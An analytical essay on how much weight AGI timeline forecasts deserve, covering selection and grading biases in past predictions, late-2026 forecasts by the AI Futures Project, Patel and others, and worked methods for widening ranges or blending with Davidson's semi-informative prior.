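AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives an example of how a collection of predictions can end up with mostly early dates. Ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it in their books and the others have no reason to, so someone collecting predictions finds only the early dates.

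If those of the nine forecasters who named 2035 or later had likewise never published, the surviving record would have five dates with a median of 2020. The group would look ten years too optimistic even after 2030. Calculating the share of all dates that have passed doesn't help when the late ones are missing.

Collectors can also miss sceptics who did speak up. An early version of the database recorded Kurzweil's side of his Turing test bet with Mitchell Kapor, but not Kapor's. It also included several 70-year predictions from a group whose members had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors had entered only the first answer as a prediction.

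Many sceptics never gave a date. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications say nothing about how soon human-level AI would arrive, and suggests that doubters had less motive to write about it. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected no spectacular results from simulating nerve cells "within the next decade or two" unless neurophysiology had a real breakthrough. That was a good forecast, but a dataset of predicted AGI dates would omit it because it gave no date for AGI.

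Selection should affect surveys less because they ask everyone the same question, and people don't need a surprising opinion to take part. When AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people, the largest gap was 23 years. From this rough comparison, it estimates that selection for publication makes the median date in public statements less than a decade too early.

The choice of who becomes an expert could matter more. People who think AI is feasible are more likely to study it, and those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians for predictions made since 2000, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives the number of people in each group:

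| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The overall median depends on whose predictions the collectors found. If they had included more AGI researchers, the median would have been earlier, even if every individual prediction stayed the same. AI Impacts concludes that selection probably makes the collected predictions decades too early, and uses the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on this bias.

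Forty-one predictions are a small sample for that conclusion. AI Impacts concedes that AGI researchers may know more, and AI's progress since then has made this explanation more plausible. Other surveys have found smaller differences between groups. In one, academics in computer science and in other fields had similar views. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared AI-company employees with economists, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of about 2.5% a year. It is easier to agree on this question than on the date of AGI, but if enthusiasm alone determined forecasts, the employees' answers should have differed from those of the other groups.

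A large survey doesn't remove the effect of who enters the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to answer its 2023 survey and found similar response rates in most groups, but everyone invited had published in AI.

Some surveys also leave doubt about whether AGI will arrive out of the headline figure. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AGI was before 2100 and, if it came by then, in what year. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Including the 20% chance of no AGI this century moves the year by which AGI is 50% likely to about 2057, judging from the experts' median quartiles.

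Predictions with short deadlines are subject to their own selection effect. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025, and eight were overestimates. jessicata also warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive soon.

Fame can also make forecasters look better than they were. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Luu then added people from memory, including Bill Gates, to have some accurate predictors for comparison, and acknowledged that this could introduce bias. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky avoided the problem by choosing three writers who were famous for their fiction and scoring only their non-fiction.

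### Graders who know what happened

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 show how much the result can depend on the grader.

| Grader | What was graded | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements | 42% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 171 of the same statements | 30% |
| Luu | a list on Wikipedia | 7% |

Kurzweil's figure includes predictions he called "essentially correct", and the volunteers' figures include "weakly true". The lists also differ, which explains part of the gap. But the two groups of volunteers graded the same statements under nearly the same instructions, and their figures still differed by 12 percentage points.

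Those instructions, published in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, were meant to limit hindsight. Graders had to read words like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and give no benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems to have an obvious meaning after September 2001 but could earlier have meant the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. Other instructions were generous, giving Kurzweil two extra years and full credit for obvious predictions. His own grading was more generous still, and according to *Kurzweil's predictions*, he read nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour.

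How the grades are combined can change the result. Volunteers later rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and 12% of all their ratings were "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* reports that if one averages the ratings for each prediction first, only three of the 105 round to "true".

Large differences between forecasters can remain whichever of these choices is made. Karnofsky reports how many long-range predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein were right, wrong or ambiguous. Their success rates are 35%, 40% and 28% if the ambiguous predictions count as failures, and 56%, 54% and 39% if they count as successes. Heinlein has the lowest rate either way, but Clarke leads under the first rule and Asimov under the second.

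AI predictions cause the same arguments. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The post by jessicata marks this false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is a poor measure. A reader objected that lines are the natural way to measure code. Another cited an evaluation that found the claim false even by that measure, and even at Anthropic. Whether AGI has arrived will be harder to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute will count it as having arrived when more than half of its panellists agree, so forecasters will be judging an event they predicted.

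### What selection cannot excuse

I. J. Good's range for the ultraintelligent machine ended in 2004, and it would have missed even if a hundred mathematicians with more cautious views had published them. Selection only weakens what we can infer about his colleagues from his forecast. Events that are still pending also can't explain why Simon and Newell's chess prediction came true thirty years late.

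One bad miss is limited evidence, because anyone who searches through enough forecasters will find some very bad misses. Good's repeated predictions add little to the case against him, because they all concern the same event. Showing that forecasters in general are overconfident requires questions chosen before anyone knew the answers. The 2021 analysis of Metaculus comes close to meeting that requirement, and it found that the ranges were too narrow, with outcomes falling both above and below them.

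The main findings about AI and technology forecasts hold up unevenly once these effects are taken into account:

| Finding | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Every AGI date that has failed was too early | It is true but uninformative, because no other kind of failure is possible before AGI arrives. |
| Public predictions of human-level AI from before 1980 were too early | Yes for the six in the cleaned database. It doesn't extend to the whole field, since about three-quarters of those who answered the 1972 poll expected to wait more than 20 years. |
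| AGI researchers expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers | Yes, in both public statements and interviews. Whether they are biased or better informed is still open. |
| Recent forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics and on language benchmarks | Yes, where organisers set the questions in advance. The results are closer to one large surprise than to many separate ones. |
| Forecasters make their ranges too narrow | Yes. It appears on many different questions, with misses in both directions. |
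| Forecasts about computing did better than other technology forecasts | Probably. Several groups of graders found it using different rules. |
| Any single success rate for Kurzweil | No. It depends too much on the grader and the list. |

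## How much weight should current AGI timelines get?

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters predicted that AGI would probably arrive within a few years, while others still expected it around 2040 or later. Someone who distrusts these dates because of the record of past predictions can move them, widen the ranges around them, or average them with an estimate that ignores what current AI can do. The choice matters because widening a range raises the probability of both early and late arrival.

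### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts separate dates for several AI milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI", the group's version of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

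Their main reason was a report by the evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Later that month he hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that they mainly disagreed about how likely AI is to improve itself explosively soon.

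Others gave dates for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance of it within a year. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold.

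| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Jurkovic, November 2026 | superintelligence | median early 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | explosive self-improvement | over 50% within about three years |
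| Erdil, November 2026 | explosive self-improvement | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil, November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030, no probability |
| Metaculus and Manifold, June 2026 | AGI | 32% before 2028, 55% before 2030, 75% before 2037 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI | median 2050, if it comes this century |
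| AI researchers, 2023 | machines better than people at every task | median 2047 |

People who run AI laboratories tend to be less precise. Elon Musk gave a deadline of the end of 2027 but no probability. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says only that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In a comment published with the statement, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman writes that the labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, which could mean one year away or five.

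The forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold are not fully consistent. They give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2039 but only a 78% chance of arriving before 2040, which should be at least as likely. People answered separate questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Several of the earliest dates also assume that nobody slows AI down. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Forecasts with this condition are harder to score. If a government or a laboratory slows development in 2027 and AGI arrives in 2035, the group can reasonably say that its forecast didn't cover that case.

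### How the dates have moved

Changes in the timelines of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland are documented unusually fully. The table combines medians from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* with the roughly 1.5-year shift in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
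|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Over the whole record, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about forty years earlier, and Lifland's moved almost thirty. The earliest figures are rough. For example, Kokotajlo's 2070 median is the group's own reading of his 30% chance by 2040. A sceptic can still point to the period from December 2022, when Kokotajlo's median first reached 2027, to January 2026. His date moved about three and a half years later in that time, so AGI stayed four or five years away.

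In 2021 Lifland heavily discounted short AGI timelines, assuming that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased towards them or had entered the field because they already believed in them. His median was 2060. A year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and moved his median to 2050. If AGI arrives before 2030, his 2021 median will have been more than thirty years too late.

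Other people have changed their minds just as quickly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term", but less than a year later he forecast superintelligence by 2030. Erdil, who appeared on an earlier podcast episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, now has a median of about 14 years for full automation. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work, then two months later called them a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin was just finishing his research for an episode on why timelines were getting longer when they shortened.

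A large change in a forecast within a few months suggests that the earlier range was too narrow, although it is sensible to update on new evidence and a forecaster with a wide range should expect the median to move. Lifland and colleagues found strong evidence of this in their own model. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They now estimate that AI is speeding up progress by at least that much.

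That is only one miss, and it depends on METR's estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a log scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, would give factors of about 1.2 and 2.4. A true figure near 1.2 would have been much less surprising.

The August forecast also shows that several methods can agree and still mislead. The AI Futures Project had used three methods to estimate when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers, based on the length of tasks AI could complete, how much it sped up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The methods used different data, but the same people had chosen the assumptions for each. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. He then gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but less than three months later he expected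 it in 2027.

### Moving the date

If forecasts have usually been too early, one can multiply the remaining time by a fixed factor. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project did this with its own scenario, *AI 2027*. AI would be able to replace software engineers in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

Correcting a forecast for past errors works when those errors were in the same direction and of similar proportion, which isn't the case for AI forecasts. The best-known early predictions of human-level AI were too early, while many recent forecasts about software and mathematics were too late. Today's dates would therefore move later if corrected for the old errors and earlier if corrected for the recent ones.

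Lifland's experience shows the difficulty. In April 2025 his group's model predicted superhuman coding AI in December 2028. He set his own median later, at 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and in August 2026 he was glad he had. By November he and his colleagues expected AI to replace human researchers in 2027. Such AI could presumably replace programmers too, so if the new forecast is right, the model's date was too late and his correction increased the error.

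### Widening the range: a worked example

Forecasters who miss in both directions need wider ranges, and the share of past outcomes that fell inside their ranges can suggest how much wider. The illustrative calculation below uses Mullins's finding that about one in six (17%) of the forecasts in RAND's 1964 report succeeded, and the assumption that the experts meant their quartile ranges to hold half the outcomes.

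If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the forecast, half of them lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the forecast and 17% lie within 0.215. The forecasters' ranges therefore extended only 0.215 true standard deviations each way when they should have extended 0.674, so they needed to be about 3.1 times as wide on that scale.

A forecast made at the end of 2026 might have a median 6 years away and quartiles at 4 and 9 years, each a factor of 1.5 from the median. Making the spread 3.1 times as wide on a log scale raises that factor to the power of 3.1, which gives about 3.5. Dividing and multiplying the median by 3.5 puts the new quartiles at about 1.7 and 21 years, or 2028 and 2048.

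Adjusting for poor past forecasts raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 from 3% to 28%, and the chance that it takes more than twenty years from 2% to 26%. People who cite those forecasts as a reason to relax about AGI are considering only the second change.

Other records give different factors:

| Record | Nominal level | Coverage | Factor | New quartiles, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
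| RAND's 1964 forecasts | 50%, assumed | 17% | 3.1 | 1.7 and 21 |
| Metaculus, numerical AI questions to July 2021 | 50% | 2 of 16 | 4.3 | 1.1 and 34 |
| Online general-knowledge quiz | 90% | 41% | 3.1 | 1.7 and 21 |
| Student software projects | 90% | 62% | 1.9 | 2.8 and 13 |

The choice of record matters more than the exact shape of the error distribution. RAND's factor would be 2.9 if errors were spread evenly instead of following a bell curve, and about 3.7 if extreme errors were much more common. The small sample is a bigger source of uncertainty than the shape. RAND's record is roughly ten successes in sixty forecasts, which is compatible with a long-run rate of anywhere from 9% to 28%, even if the outcomes were independent. Those rates give factors of about 5.8 and 1.9.

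The factor depends even more on the nominal level. If the experts had meant their ranges as 80% intervals, it would be 6.0. But RAND's ranges were the quartiles of a panel's answers, which measure disagreement among the experts. If RAND's experts were as unsure as the seven engineers in the earlier example, they would have expected coverage below 17%, and their individual ranges would have needed no widening.

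The calculation also assumes that forecasts were centred correctly. Coverage would still have been 17% if the experts' spreads had been right but waits had tended to be 2.6 times as long as they expected. Correcting the same forecast for this bias would move its median to mid-2042 and its quartiles to about 2037 and 2050. Coverage would also have been the same if waits had tended to be 2.6 times shorter than expected. To tell these cases apart, a scorer needs to know whether the missed events came before or after the predicted intervals.

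On an ordinary scale of years, widening the range by a factor of 3.1 would put the lower quartile slightly before the forecast was made. The log scale avoids this, but it can still give strange answers close to the present. The widened range gives AGI a 17% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Evidence about current AI might justify lowering or raising that figure, but a formula based on forecasts from 1964 can't take it into account.

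Forecasters often widen only the late end of their intervals. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought his model was too confident in giving a 70% chance that AI could replace software engineers by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. This allows more for delay, but not for the model's forecast being too slow. Three months later, it appeared to have been too slow.

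### Blending with a prior

One can also average a forecast with a prior, a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built one for AGI, which he defines as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks how likely AGI by a given year should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI.

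He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next attempt has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. If each year counts as one attempt and 64 have failed, AGI would have a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance of arriving in the next sixteen.

The rule starts by giving AGI a 50% chance in the very first year, which is far too high. Davidson replaces this with a much smaller chance, 1/*X*. In the simplest version of his framework, the chance of success within the next *m* years after *n* failed years is

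*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first 16 years | Chance in the next 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Decades without AGI are strong evidence only against the view that it would arrive quickly. Someone who always thought AGI would take centuries learns almost nothing from the first 64 years. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far should reduce confidence in very early dates, but can't by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. A much lower estimate requires believing from the start that AGI would be extremely difficult.

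Davidson prefers a first-year chance of AGI between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based partly on how often scientific fields achieve their most ambitious goals. He admits that this choice is subjective and affects the answer more than anything else. Counting researchers' work instead of calendar years raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raises it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. After combining these methods and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate would fall to 4.6%.

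The forecast in the widening example gives AGI an 80% chance by the end of 2036. Averaging it equally with Davidson's 4.6% gives 42%, while giving the forecast three times as much weight gives 61%. Nothing in the record of old forecasts says which weights are right. The corrections compare as follows, with the equal blend's median estimated roughly:

| Forecast | AGI by end of 2028 | AGI by end of 2036 | Median |
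|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 80% | end of 2032 |
| Waits 2.6 times as long | under 1% | 23% | mid-2042 |
| Spread 3.1 times as wide | 28% | 61% | end of 2032 |
| Equal blend with Davidson's prior | about 2% | 42% | early 2040s |

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's framework, objects that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that a probability for one is useless. Davidson replies that the framework's imaginary attempts needn't be literally real. He says they produce a reasonable range of beliefs about how much total time or effort AGI will take, and that one could start from that range instead.

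Davidson also acknowledges that the prior is less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. A prior for the release date of the next iPhone, for example, is useless once Apple has announced the date. Much of the disagreement among today's forecasters is about whether AI progress can be measured this way yet. Forecasters should give the prior little weight if they think METR's measurements are informative, and more if they think METR is measuring the wrong things.

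### The case for a heavy discount

In Davidson's table, the failure of past AGI predictions mostly counts against people who expected success almost immediately. It is therefore better evidence against a 90% chance of AGI by 2028 than against a 20% chance by 2036. This weakens the usual argument for discounting current timelines, which is that every predicted date that has passed was wrong.

Sceptics also argue that nobody can learn to predict AGI, because it arrives at most once and the feedback comes too late. Today's forecasters answer that they check their predictions against smaller milestones every few months. This is an improvement over Good and Minsky, who had little to check theirs against. But the milestones only show whether AI is improving as fast as expected, and forecasters still have to guess how much improvement AGI requires.

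Definitions are a more serious problem. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the arrival of a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which humans can no longer change the outcome. Even Kokotajlo's record of AGI medians combines several events. His 2018 figure was for machines reaching parity with humans, his November 2020 figure for a "point of no return", and his November 2023 figure for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Some of the change in his dates may therefore come from changes in the event he was predicting.

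The AI Futures Project's newer definitions are more precise, but they describe choices that a company may never face. No company is likely to test them by firing all its human researchers, so judges will have to decide what the company would prefer, and they may disagree by a year or more about when a definition was met.

The apparent consensus in November should also get somewhat less weight, because Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project relied on the same METR report, and Patel cited it among his evidence. If METR overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, all three would be too early. Mowshowitz thought they were on the right track but worried that some were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complained that people should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published much of the evidence.

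### The case for a light discount

Those who trust the new dates point out that forecasters now measure AI's abilities directly. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In the simplest extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues, the superhuman researcher arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some of these extrapolations don't even assume that AI will speed up progress any further.

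Moravec and Kurzweil also extrapolated measured trends, and computers kept improving much as they expected. They were less certain how much computing power would be enough for human-level intelligence. Today's forecasters have the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project admits that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace software engineers, or whether any length is enough. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of that length from three years of work to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him.

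When a trend is faster, underestimating the threshold makes a forecast wrong by less time. If a forecaster sets the threshold ten times too low, AI needs 3.3 more doublings than expected. That adds five years if the measure doubles every eighteen months, as hardware performance roughly did for decades. It adds about seventeen months if the measure doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated for the extra speed that AI gives programmers. This is a good reason to discount today's trend forecasts less than Moravec's, provided the fast trend continues.

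The starting value can matter just as much. In his simplest model, Kokotajlo assumed in August that AI made programmers twice as fast and could replace them once it made them 20 times as fast. The extra speed doubles every five months in this model, so getting there takes about 21 months. If AI had made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, his lower bound from a METR study, it would take about 44 months.

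AI systems are also meeting milestones, most visibly in mathematics. Patel notes that models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and that in 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because researchers can quickly measure whether a new method works.

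His critics doubt that this success will spread to other work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. One critic, Cindy Wu, argues that the hard part of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game. Patel replies that researchers already have general measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it learns a new video game.

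Erdil accepts that AI is helping researchers, but doesn't think the evidence shows that better AI can keep producing still better AI with a fixed supply of computing power and little new data. Old forecasts can't settle whether this feedback loop would work, because nobody in 1964 or 1993 had such a process to observe. Applying a historical discount to Kokotajlo's date, however large, therefore wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

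The last argument for a light discount is that recent forecasts have often underestimated the speed of AI progress, especially in mathematics. This is a reason not to automatically move today's dates later, but a weaker reason to move them earlier, because forecasters have already responded to those errors. Forecasters who keep correcting for their latest error may always lag behind events. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, lengthened their timelines during 2025, shortly before events pushed them to do the opposite.

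The record therefore supports widening the ranges of current timelines more than it supports moving them much earlier or later, though it doesn't show exactly how much to widen them. Sceptics' ranges should be widened too, because Erdil's median of 2040 is no less open to error than a median of 2028.

### Planning for a wide range or a late date

Suppose a government wants to build a tool for monitoring AI development, which would take three years and be useful only if it is ready before AGI. It is also considering a fifteen-year programme to train a generation of specialists. The table applies the earlier forecasts to both projects.

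| Forecast | Tool too late if work starts now | Tool too late if work starts in two years | Training finishes before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 38% | 6% |
| Spread 3.1 times as wide | 36% | 46% | 31% |
| Waits 2.6 times as long | under 1% | 3% | 52% |

With a late date, the government can put off the tool for two years at little risk and concentrate on training. With a wide range, waiting adds ten percentage points to the chance that the tool comes too late, but the training also has a 31% chance of finishing in time, so both projects may be worth funding. Under the original forecast, the tool is urgent and the training looks like a poor investment.

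Mowshowitz recommends plans that allow for superintelligence arriving in 2027 but don't fail if it doesn't. Jurkovic goes further and argues that most people without technical skills who work on AI safety should switch to efforts that could slow AI development within 6 to 12 months. A median of early 2028 supports that advice better than a range that runs to 2048. Someone with the wider range might shift part of their effort and keep some ten-year projects.

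The size of a disagreement about dates also matters less than how soon those dates are. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were not converging as the dates approached. One of the forecasters replied that medians of one day and ten days would call for similar actions, despite the tenfold difference. A one-year gap affects plans more when it separates half a year from a year and a half than when the dates are a decade away.

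AGI timelines also differ from weather forecasts because governments and companies can affect the date. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development, so that society has the option of taking more time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Someone who thinks AGI is probably decades away would reject Lifland's proposal, because a pause would sacrifice a lot if they were right. The same person could still support building the tools, since that would sacrifice far less and the tools must already exist to be usable in an emergency.
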